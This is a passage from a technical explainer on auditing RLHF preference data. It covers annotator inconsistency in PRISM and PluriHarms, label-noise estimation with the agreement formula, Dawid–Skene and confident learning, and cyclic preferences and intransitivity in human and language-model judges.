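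| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the task, misused the scale or did not pay attention | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the annotator's values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled | Train on it, and preserve differences between people |

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal which category applies. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and justify their choices. On four trials each, the page where they wrote their justification secretly showed the response they had rejected. They didn't notice on 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. But the page showed only one response, so the result may partly reflect poor memory for unfamiliar text. Someone who forgets which response they chose might still choose it again.

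### The PRISM results

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. One of them, PRISM, links 68,371 scored responses to the 1,500 people who scored them, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The researchers searched for near-duplicate items scored by the same person and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs, or 20%, but an appendix reports 24,138 among 43,933, or 55%, at the same similarity threshold. Neither figure measures only how often people change their scores for the same item, because different responses can deserve different scores. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts were identical but the responses differed at least slightly.

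In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical, yet the two scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A third gave 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but they had used the content to decide whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about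 it.

PRISM's design could also explain the unstable scores. Participants first scored responses from up to four models side by side, and the highest-scoring model continued the conversation (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026, *PRISM-X*). A participant might reasonably give a greeting 100 beside three clumsy ones and 50 beside a better one. The greeting's score would then vary even if the participant ranked the same two greetings in the same order every time, and only the ranking matters for a preference pair.

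### The PluriHarms results

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. No prompt was repeated, so Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset to test whether people rated reworded prompts consistently. They found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 comparisons within the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of the comparisons. But they thought that in four of the seven pairs one prompt really was more harmful, for example because it described children abusing a cat more graphically. After allowing for this, they judged 11.6% of the comparisons strongly inconsistent.

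The best evidence comes from three pairs of prompts treated as equivalent. In 16.7% of those comparisons, the same person's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One person scored one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. A single researcher had decided that the two reactor prompts meant the same thing, but the group as a whole rated one of them 15 points lower, perhaps because it asked for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", which sounded more like engineering than sabotage.

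The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points. This part of the analysis used neither the repeated items nor the reworded ones. It measured how widely each person's ratings spread within a harm theme, such as child safety or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of equally many of their ratings drawn at random

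Three language models assigned prompts to themes. The researchers kept only the assignments on which all three models agreed and, for each annotator, only the themes in which that annotator had rated at least five prompts. A ratio near 1 means that knowing a prompt's theme does not help predict how the annotator will rate it. The researchers then split the annotators at the median, so "filtering" removed about half of the 100.

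The half with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. If the halves are equal in size, removing either one moves the overall mean by half that gap, or 6.6 points.

To count flips, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating exceeded 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, filtering to the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published 18.6% seems to add the two counts. The 11% flipped by filtering is probably higher than in an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, where a few votes can change the majority.

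It is also doubtful that the ratio measures inconsistency. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms from prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary within a theme. Suppose one person rates five child-safety prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how harmful each request is, and uses the same range for other themes. Their ratio is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Someone who rates every child-safety prompt about 90 and every business prompt about 10 has a ratio near 0 and counts as highly consistent. Blanket judgments like these could also explain why the "consistent" half was stricter.

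### Whether to remove unstable answers

An unstable preference can still be real. Someone who picks A over B three times out of four gives the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone flipping a coin. Over 20 repeats, they would match themselves about 12 or 13 times and the coin flipper about 10, with a standard deviation of about 2 for each. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this person's choices as a score difference of 1.1 in A's favor. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such labels can be defensible. They are concerned about answers that reflect no preference, or that depend on wording and position.

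Even non-attitudes may do little harm if they are random. If annotators don't care which of two greetings is better, their labels will split about evenly, and a reward model will learn to score the greetings about equally. The labels become misleading when something irrelevant decides the choice, such as which greeting came second. So a low repeat rate matters more when the dataset also fails the order or rewording test.

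Filtering can also remove a point of view. The filter used by Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude the more permissive half of the annotators, though probably not a recognizable demographic group, since they found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio. If the labels are meant to apply the designers' policy, the designers can check which half follows it better. If the annotators' authority comes from being a representative panel, removing half of them for their rating pattern changes the panel's collective judgment.

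Keeping only annotators who give the same answer twice would also keep those who consistently misread the instructions. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), GPT-4o relabeled news articles by topic and reached an alpha of 0.93 with its own earlier labels, compared with about 0.80 for a person. GPT-4o was therefore more consistent than the person, though not necessarily more accurate.

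### Could working conditions shift everyone's answers?

Annotators might also give stable answers that would have been different under better working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained stress or exposure to distressing material changes what annotators prefer. They suspect that strained annotators favor responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation over ones that move on to advice or professional help. Nobody has tested whether strain changes preference labels, and the evidence of strain itself comes mostly from content moderators and safety labelers.

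If a fraction f of labels comes from strained annotators, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating response by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, a score advantage of 0.12. More labels from the same workforce would not remove this shift. In the policy objective from earlier, with β = 0.1, the 0.12 advantage multiplies the odds of the validating response by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. These inputs are illustrative, and the 3.3 figure assumes a perfectly optimized policy.

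Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Annotators' preference for unconditional validation rises with their cumulative exposure to distressing content.
- Trained models show the validating style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on trauma-related prompts.
- On prompts about distress, affected models offer more validation relative to advice and referrals.
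- On borderline safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models engage supportively more often and give fewer formulaic refusals.

Only the first prediction concerns the labels, and testing it requires annotator records that companies keep private. The others could come true for unrelated reasons, such as a company deliberately making its model warmer. The planned pilot study, on three published versions of one model, would test whether the measures of emotional style work, not whether stress caused the style.

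An ordinary repeat test could miss this effect, because an annotator who is equally strained both times may give the same answer twice. An auditor with timestamps and annotator identities could instead repeat items early and late in a shift, or before and after a run of distressing prompts. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed steady over time after the auditor accounted for changes in topic, model version and instructions.

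## Estimating the share of wrong labels

Neither agreement nor stability is a label noise rate, but a little algebra turns one into the other. Suppose every pair has one right label, and each of two annotators misses it with probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement a is

a = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

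The example file's 73% agreement gives a noise rate of 16%. The equation has a second solution, 84%, in which both annotators are usually wrong. With 1,000 shared pairs, the 95% interval for agreement is about 70–76%, which corresponds to a noise rate of 14–18%. If the rest of the file is similar, about 8,000 of its 50,000 labels are wrong.

That interval covers only sampling error. The formula also assumes that a right label exists, that the annotators' errors are independent, and that all pairs are equally hard. Each situation below produces 73% agreement, so the formula gives 16% for all of them:

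| What is happening | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Both annotators err on 16% of pairs, independently | 16% |
| The public is split 84 to 16 on every pair, and annotators honestly report their own taste | 0% |
| Both pick the longer response on 28% of pairs, as in the earlier table | 32% |
| Half the pairs are easy (5% errors) and half are hard (33% errors) | 19% |
| 46% of pairs are obvious, and both annotators guess on the rest | 27% |
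| The second annotator never errs | 27% of the first annotator's |

The 0% in the second row becomes 16% if the labels should match the majority's taste.

The estimate is too low when annotators share mistakes or when some pairs are harder than others. In general, two equally accurate annotators agree at a rate of 1 − 2e plus twice the chance that both are wrong. That chance is e² if their errors are independent and all pairs are equally hard. It is higher if the annotators share a habit or if their errors cluster on the hard pairs, which raises agreement and so lowers the estimated error rate. Without these two assumptions, 73% agreement shows only that the annotators' average error rate is at least 13.5%, because exactly one of them is wrong on each of the 27% of pairs where they differ.

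### Several annotators: the Dawid–Skene method

With three or more annotators, an auditor can estimate a separate error rate for each. The usual method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, treats the right labels as unknown. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they report each label when a given label is right. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps that the method repeats until the numbers settle:

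1. Use the current error rates to calculate, for every item, the probability that each label is right.
2. Use those probabilities as weights to recalculate the error rates and the overall share of each label.

Suppose a third annotator labels the example file's 1,000 shared pairs. All three agree on 540 of them. The first annotator disagrees with both others on 160 pairs, the second on 110 and the third on 190. If the order of the responses is random, a single error rate can replace each annotator's full confusion matrix.

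The auditor starts by assuming the majority is always right, which gives error rates of 16%, 11% and 19% for the three annotators. When the second annotator is in the minority on a pair, either the majority is right or it is wrong. If it is right, only the second annotator erred, which has probability 0.84 × 0.11 × 0.81 = 0.075. If it is wrong, the first and third both erred and the second did not, which has probability 0.16 × 0.89 × 0.19 = 0.027. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.027), or 73%. The same calculation gives 87% when the first annotator is in the minority, 91% when the third is, and over 99% when all three agree.

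In the second step, the first annotator's expected errors are 87% of the 160 pairs where the others outvoted them, plus a small share of the pairs where they voted with the majority, since the majority may be wrong. The total is 188 expected errors, which raises the first annotator's estimated error rate from 16% to 19%.

| | First annotator | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 16% | 11% | 19% |
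| After one round | 19% | 12% | 23% |
| Once the numbers settle | 21% | 11% | 24% |

By the end, the majority has only a 59% chance of being right when it outvotes the second annotator. If the first annotator also labeled the rest of the file, it has about 10,300 wrong labels, not 8,000.

A second solution, with each annotator's accuracy and error rate swapped, would fit the labels equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language-model judges, chooses the solution that agrees with the majority vote. Two annotators don't provide enough information to estimate a separate error rate for each. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses the method with only two language models, but anchors it with 400 human labels.

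An extension called GLAD lets items differ in difficulty. It sets the chance of a correct label to σ(ability × easiness), with one ability per annotator and one easiness per item. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and every annotator is guessing on an item with an easiness of 0.

Dawid–Skene can still underestimate error rates when annotators share mistakes. If all three annotators had the length habit from the first table, any two would agree on 73% of pairs, and Dawid–Skene would estimate each one's error rate at 16% when the true rate is 32%. *CARE* (2026) tries to separate quality from hidden influences that language-model judges share, such as length and style. Dawid–Skene, one of its baselines, combined the verdicts of 11 to 20 small and medium-sized judges into labels that were right only 55–74% of the time, depending on the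 dataset. Some of those errors could be due to weak judges rather than shared influences.

### Why one label per pair is not enough

Most preference files have only one label per pair. Let q be the chance that a careful annotator prefers response A, and let e be the chance that carelessness flips the label. The chance that the file records a win for A is then

p = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = (1 − 2e)q + e

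Suppose an auditor groups many similar pairs and finds that A wins 80% of the time. Several explanations fit exactly:

| Noise rate e | Careful annotators who prefer A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 100% |

More pairs would make the 80% figure more precise but would not help to choose between the rows, because sharp preferences with noise look the same as soft preferences without it.

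*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) shows that with C possible labels, each item needs at least 2C − 1 noisy labels to identify the true label shares, which means three for a choice between two responses. In one three-class example, the observed shares are 25%, 45% and 30%, but the true share of the second class could be 59% under one pattern of errors and 70% under another. The paper's method borrows labels from similar items to avoid paying for more. This seems risky for preference data, since two pairs of answers about a drug dose can differ by one digit and need opposite labels.

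Another approach is to assume that some items are clear-cut. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) uses this assumption to pick the "cleanest" explanation that fits the data. For preference pairs, an auditor could look at the most lopsided comparisons in the file. If coherent answers beat gibberish 95% of the time, then e is at most 5%, and exactly 5% if no careful annotator would ever choose the gibberish. This estimate applies to the whole file only if annotators are as careful on close pairs as on obvious ones.

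Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe the same ambiguity in terms of effort. Their annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the others, which is the formula above with e = (1 − η)/2. If an expert prefers A with probability s, the chance that the annotator and the expert agree is

½ + 2η(q − ½)(s − ½)

The agreement rate depends on the product of annotator effort and preference strength, so it can't separate the two on its own. In three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, preferences on most pairs were near 50/50. Even an inspector who knew the true preference probabilities would have needed 100 to 500 labels per annotator to distinguish careful annotators from less careful ones with reasonable confidence.

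One recommendation is to have annotators label some pairs twice, because how often an annotator repeats their own label doesn't depend on how much other annotators disagree. If the example file's annotators repeat 90% of their own labels, have a fixed preference on every pair, and make independent slips, the agreement formula gives a slip rate of about 5%. The rest of the 16% would then come from lasting differences between annotators.

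### Confident learning

Confident learning uses a model's predictions to find suspicious labels, so it can run on a file with one label per item. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed it for ordinary classification, such as naming the object in a photo, and released it as the open-source software Cleanlab. It has five steps:

1. Split the data into parts (four in the original experiments). Train a classifier on all but one part and predict the labels in the part left out, then repeat for the others. The classifier then never trains on the label it has to predict.
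2. For each label, average the probability that the classifier gives it over the items that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Count an item under a label if the classifier's probability for that label reaches the threshold. If an item reaches several thresholds, use the most probable label. If it reaches none, leave it out.
4. Scale up the counts to match the number of items that carry each label. The share of items counted under a different label from their own is the estimated noise rate.
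5. Remove or review the suspicious items, starting with those where the classifier most strongly favors another label.

Take 1,000 responses, half of them labeled good and half bad, with thresholds of 0.70 for good and 0.65 for bad. If a response labeled bad has a predicted probability of 0.75 of being good, it counts as an error. If its probabilities are 0.60 for good and 0.40 for bad, it reaches neither threshold. The counts might be:

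| | Counted as good | Counted as bad | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled good | 300 | 30 | 170 |
| Labeled bad | 60 | 240 | 200 |

The method flags 90 of the 1,000 labels, or 9%. Scaling each group up to 500 labels turns 30 out of 330 into about 45 and 60 out of 300 into 100, so an estimated 145 labels are wrong, or about 15%. A published "noise rate" could be either the flagged share or the scaled-up estimate.

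Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the errors exactly if the classifier's probabilities fall on the correct side of each threshold. They also assume that every item has a true label and that the chance of an error depends only on that label. They acknowledge that without some condition on the classifier's probabilities, nobody can separate label noise from the classifier's mistakes.

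### Published noise rates for five datasets

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab on five public datasets and divided the number of flagged labels by the total:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 1,702 of 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 1,013 of 28,264 | 3.58% |
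| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 5,957 of 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful–harmless data) | People | 125,334 of 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP (comparisons inferred from Reddit votes) | People | 169,809 of 355,456 | 47.77% |

The method behind the figures doesn't support the conclusion that almost half of SHP is wrong or that PKU-SafeRLHF is nearly perfect.

Pan and colleagues use labels on single responses, not on pairs. They get these labels by splitting HelpSteer's helpfulness score, UltraFeedback's overall score and PKU-SafeRLHF's severity of harm into high and low. The main text puts the split at the mean and the appendix at the median. The appendix names Cleanlab but not the classifier used for these five estimates, and it doesn't explain how the comparisons in HH-RLHF and SHP were converted to labels on single responses. For HH-RLHF, the researchers probably labeled each chosen response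 good and each rejected one bad, because they have 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the public training split.

That conversion creates apparent errors even when every comparison is right. Suppose response quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, annotators compare random pairs and always choose the better response, and the classifier perfectly predicts each response's chance of winning. A response with quality 0.3 beats 30% of other responses, so it has a 30% chance of being labeled good. Both thresholds are two thirds. Confident learning flags every winner with quality below one third and every loser with quality above two thirds. These make up 11% of the labels, though none is wrong, and scaling up raises the estimate to 17%.

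A weak classifier raises the estimated noise rate. If its predictions are unrelated to the labels, about half of the labels fall on the wrong side of the thresholds, and the estimate is about 50%. SHP's estimate of 47.77% is close to that, which could mean that its labels are nearly random or that the classifier couldn't predict which response was preferred because it saw only one of the two.

Keeping the pairs intact would remove the conversion problem, but pairs of responses with similar scores would still be a problem. Suppose one response in every pair leads by one point under the Bradley–Terry model, and the classifier is given all the scores. Annotators pick the lower-scored response 27% of the time, and confident learning flags all of those choices. It therefore estimates that 27% of the labels are wrong, even if every annotator reported their preference honestly and they just disagreed.

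Human checks of flagged labels in other fields also found both errors and ambiguous cases. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran confident learning on ten datasets of images, text and audio, and showed flagged items to five crowdworkers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. By this standard, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong on average, with a range from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips. In the IMDB film reviews, which are labeled positive or negative, 725 of 1,310 flagged labels counted as errors. A majority of workers supported the opposite label in only 173 of those cases, and no answer had a majority in the other 552. Cases without a majority are probably at least as common among preference labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label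 Uncertainty* (2021) found that the labels flagged by confident learning in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, did not match the errors that people recognized.

The low figures call for as much caution as the high ones. They show that the classifier rarely contradicts the labels with confidence, as one would expect if the labels follow a regular pattern, right or wrong. Labels that always favored the longer response would also produce a low figure. The 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF also seems to concern how harmful a response is, which can be much clearer than which of two responses is better. PKU's preference data was one of the datasets that Liu and colleagues found to be mostly near 50/50.

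Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat the three datasets with low estimates as reliable ground truth in their later experiments. An auditor would do better to have a person read the flagged examples, and to report how many of the labels that person would change.

### Noise that depends on the pair

A single noise rate also doesn't show where the errors are. The chance of an error may depend only on the true label (class-dependent noise) or on the item as well (instance-dependent noise). *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) writes the first as P(observed label | true label) and the second as P(observed label | true label, item).

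Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs. Annotators mislabel 5% of those pairs and 27% of the pairs where the shorter response is better. The overall noise rate is 16%, the same as the first estimate for the example file. If the errors were spread evenly, annotators would choose the longer response in half of all pairs, which is the correct share. Here they choose it in 61%, so a reward model trained on these labels learns to favor length.

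In principle, repeated labels can reveal noise that varies between items. *InstanT* (2023) includes a proof that three labels per item are necessary and sufficient for this, provided that each carries some information about the true label. Few preference files have three, so other methods add assumptions, such as a maximum noise rate, or use a small set of labels known to be right.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, take the second approach. They train a network to predict two noise rates for every response: the chance that a good one carries the label bad, μ, and the chance that a bad one carries the label good, ν. With good written as 1 and bad as 0, these rates turn each observed label into a corrected one:

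corrected label = (observed label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

This correction reverses the formula from the discussion of single labels, with separate rates for the two kinds of error. A corrected label can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because it only has to be right on average. The network adjusts its estimates of these rates until the corrected labels resemble the clean ones on responses with similar text. The measure of resemblance is optimal transport, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The reward model then trains with a loss that accounts for the estimated rates.

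To test this, Pan and colleagues treated the original labels in three datasets as clean. They set aside 5% of the training labels and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that varied by response. The table shows R², the share of the variation in held-out labels that the reward model predicted. A model with an R² of zero does no better than always predicting the average, and one with a negative R² does worse.

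| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one noise rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best method without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with separate rates for each response | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Separate rates helped much more than a single rate. The advantage over the best method without clean labels was smaller, at 0.02 to 0.06. The noise was synthetic, though, and real annotators' mistakes may follow patterns that are harder to learn. The experiments also used labels on single responses, with pairs left for future work.

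An auditor can use a clean sample more directly by having careful reviewers relabel randomly chosen pairs and counting the changes. If they change 80 of 500 labels, the noise rate is 16%, give or take 3 percentage points. This estimate doesn't assume that errors are independent or that pairs are equally hard. Splitting the sample can also show where the errors are. In the length example, 250 pairs of each kind would be enough to show the difference, with error rates of about 5% and 27% and margins of about 3 and 6 points.

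The reviewers' labels still have to be right by the standard the auditor chose. Reviewers who tend to prefer long answers, as the experts in *Style Over Substance* did, would approve many labels that favor length, so the estimated noise rate would be too low.

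## Cyclic preferences: A over B, B over C, C over A

An auditor can check the 16% noise estimate against another part of the example file. On 300 prompts, annotators compared every pair among three responses. On 40 of these, the labels form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no ranking of the three responses fits them. The intransitivity rate is the share of fully compared triples that form a cycle, here 40/300, or 13.3%. Whether that is high depends on how many cycles ordinary mistakes would produce.

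### Cycles from random error

Three comparisons with two outcomes each have eight possible results. Six fit a ranking and two are cycles, one in each direction. Annotators who flipped coins would therefore produce cycles in 25% of triples, so a dataset with that rate is no more consistent than random labels.

Now suppose the right order is A, B, C, and each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A cycle can arise in two ways:

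- Only the A–C label is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)².
- The A–B and B–C labels are both wrong and the A–C label is right, which has probability e²(1 − e).

These add up to e(1 − e). Two such annotators agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so the expected intransitivity rate is half their disagreement rate. At 73% agreement, the rate is 13.5%, or about 40 cycles in 300 triples, give or take 6. The file has 40, so random error can explain all of them.

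This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the baseline depends on where the errors fall. Each row below gives 73% agreement:

| Where annotators make errors | Cycles expected in 300 triples |
|---|---|
| Equally often on every comparison | 40 |
| Mostly on close pairs, following the Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores | 26 |
| Only between neighbours: on 81% of triples they guess on A–B and B–C but always get A–C right | 61 |

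The Bradley–Terry figure is low because A and C are furthest apart, so annotators rarely get that comparison wrong. In the last row, annotators can't see small differences, so they guess between A and B and between B and C, and a cycle appears whenever both guesses are wrong.

Relabelling is a better test than comparing the rate with a baseline. The auditor can ask the same annotators to judge the 40 cyclic triples again, once they have had time to forget them. If the original cycles came from evenly spread errors, about 5 of the 40 would form a cycle again. If they came from guessing between equally good responses, about 10 would. If the annotators really held cyclic preferences and repeated 90% of their labels, about 29 would.

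### Cycles without any mistakes

A careful person can produce a cycle by weighing different features in different comparisons. Suppose response A is the warmest but has two small factual errors, B is fairly warm and has one, and C is curt and has none. An annotator who overlooks a difference of one error chooses the warmer response, preferring A to B and B to C. But A has two more errors than C, which is too many to overlook, so the annotator prefers C to A. The psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated this pattern with gambles in 1969. People ignored small differences in the chance of winning and chose the larger prize, until the difference became too large to ignore. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation for cycles in preference data.

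Groups can also have cyclic preferences when none of their members do. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it needs only three annotators:

| Annotator | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, and the majorities form a cycle.

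Whether the auditor finds a cycle depends on how the project assigned the comparisons. If one annotator labels all three, there is never a cycle. If all three annotators vote on every comparison, the majority preferences always form one. If each comparison goes to one annotator at random, 9 of the 27 possible assignments (33%) produce a cycle. Even though no annotator has made a mistake, this rate is higher than coin flips would give.

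So an auditor needs to know who labelled each comparison. The 67% win rates in this example would also appear if every annotator shared the same cyclic preference and mislabelled a third of the pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying the types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise choices. Cycles also often occur with near ties and subjective tasks, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

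### Counting cycles when comparisons are missing

Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. They contain no triples, so their intransitivity rate is undefined, not zero. A rate of zero is also meaningless if the developers derived the pairs from annotators' rankings or from scores given to each response separately, because such pairs cannot form a cycle even if the annotators' preferences did.

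When a prompt has more than three responses and annotators compared every pair, the auditor can count cycles without listing them. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the method in 1940. For n responses, where response i won wᵢ comparisons,

number of cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

The first term is the number of triples. The second is the number of triples in which one response beat both others, which are the ones that fit a ranking. If four responses won 3, 1, 1 and 1 comparisons, there is 4 − 3 = 1 cyclic triple, made up of the three responses that won once each.

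When every pair has a label, checking triples is enough to detect whether the preferences contain a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that any longer cycle in such a dataset contains a three-way one. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

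A four-way cycle may contain no complete triple when some comparisons are missing. HodgeRank, which Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues published in 2011, handles this case. It finds the scores that best fit the recorded leads and treats the remainder as inconsistency. Suppose annotators on a graded scale put A ahead of B by 2 points and B ahead of C by 2, but A ahead of C by only 1. The best-fitting scores are 1, 0 and −1, which imply leads of 1, 1 and 2. The squares of the recorded leads add up to 9 and those of the fitted leads to 6, so a third of the variation is cyclic. HodgeRank still needs comparisons that form a loop, which a single pair per prompt can't provide.

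### What a single score does with a cycle

Suppose a file has equally many labels for A over B, B over C and C over A. The three score differences must add up to zero, so a reward model can't make all of them positive. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three are zero, which gives the responses equal scores. This does little harm, because equal scores don't push a policy trained on them to change how often it gives each response relative to the others.

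The result is much worse if one of the comparisons is missing. If the three Condorcet annotators compared A with B and B with C, but nobody compared A with C, the reward model would learn a lead of 0.69 points from each 67% majority. That puts A ahead of C by 1.39 points, so the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when 67% prefer C. With β = 0.1, a fully optimized policy would multiply the odds of A against C by about a million. The same fault can occur between kinds of response in a dataset with one pair per prompt. For example, one prompt might have a detailed answer and a brief one, and another a brief answer and a funny one, so the reward model has to infer how detailed answers compare with funny ones.

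Liu and colleagues say that a reward model captures a set of preferences if, in every pair, it gives the higher score to the response that the majority prefers. The size of the lead doesn't matter, so the definition covers many models besides Bradley–Terry. They show that when no pair is tied, such a model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

It is less clear how often this condition fails. Liu and colleagues randomly split a population among the six possible rankings of three responses many times, and about 6% of the splits produced a cycle. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, and they conclude that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences.

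That conclusion goes too far, because a score can get almost every pair right even if there is a cycle somewhere among thousands of responses. The proof also assumes that annotators draw their rankings at random from a model in which no response is more than a fixed factor more attractive than another, which rules out very bad responses. And a cycle may not include the best response. In an example from the same paper, three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats each of them with 51–53% of the vote. A reward model can't order the three correctly, but it can still rank the fourth highest.

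### Hidden context

A reward model can also contradict the majority when there is no cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that when labels depend on *hidden context*, Bradley–Terry training orders responses by their Borda count. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects the labels but is invisible to the reward model, such as which annotator gave them. Borda count is a voting method that gives a response credit for every alternative it beats on every ballot. If the file compares all pairs equally often, this orders responses by their average win rate.

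Suppose a prompt asks how vaccines work. A is a technical answer, B is a plain answer with some detail, and C is a plain answer with almost no detail. Sixty percent of annotators rank them A, B, C. The other 40% find A unreadable and rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against the others | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
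| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, so by the theorem some reward model could capture these preferences, but ordinary training doesn't produce it. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B ahead of A by 0.30 points, which predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

This is a fault in the reward model if the labels are votes and the majority should decide. But B is nobody's last choice, and a panel might well choose it as a compromise. The result's dependence on C is more worrying. Without C in the file, A would score higher than B, so the developers' decision to include one response can determine which of two other responses the policy learns to prefer. An intransitivity rate can't detect any of this, because the majority votes on these three pairs contain no cycle.

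### How often model judges produce cycles

The measured rates come from language-model judges, most of them old by late-2026 standards, so the patterns in the rates matter more than their exact values.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. The judges compared each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. They measured intransitivity in two ways. The first is the percentage of instructions on which the judge's verdicts on three models' answers were intransitive. This counts a near tie in the wrong direction the same as a confident contradiction, so the second measure uses the judge's probabilities. It predicts each win rate from the other two with the Bradley–Terry formula, then measures the distance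 between the predicted and actual rates.

Win rates between models can be slightly inconsistent without forming a cycle. For example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. If these win rates were consistent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

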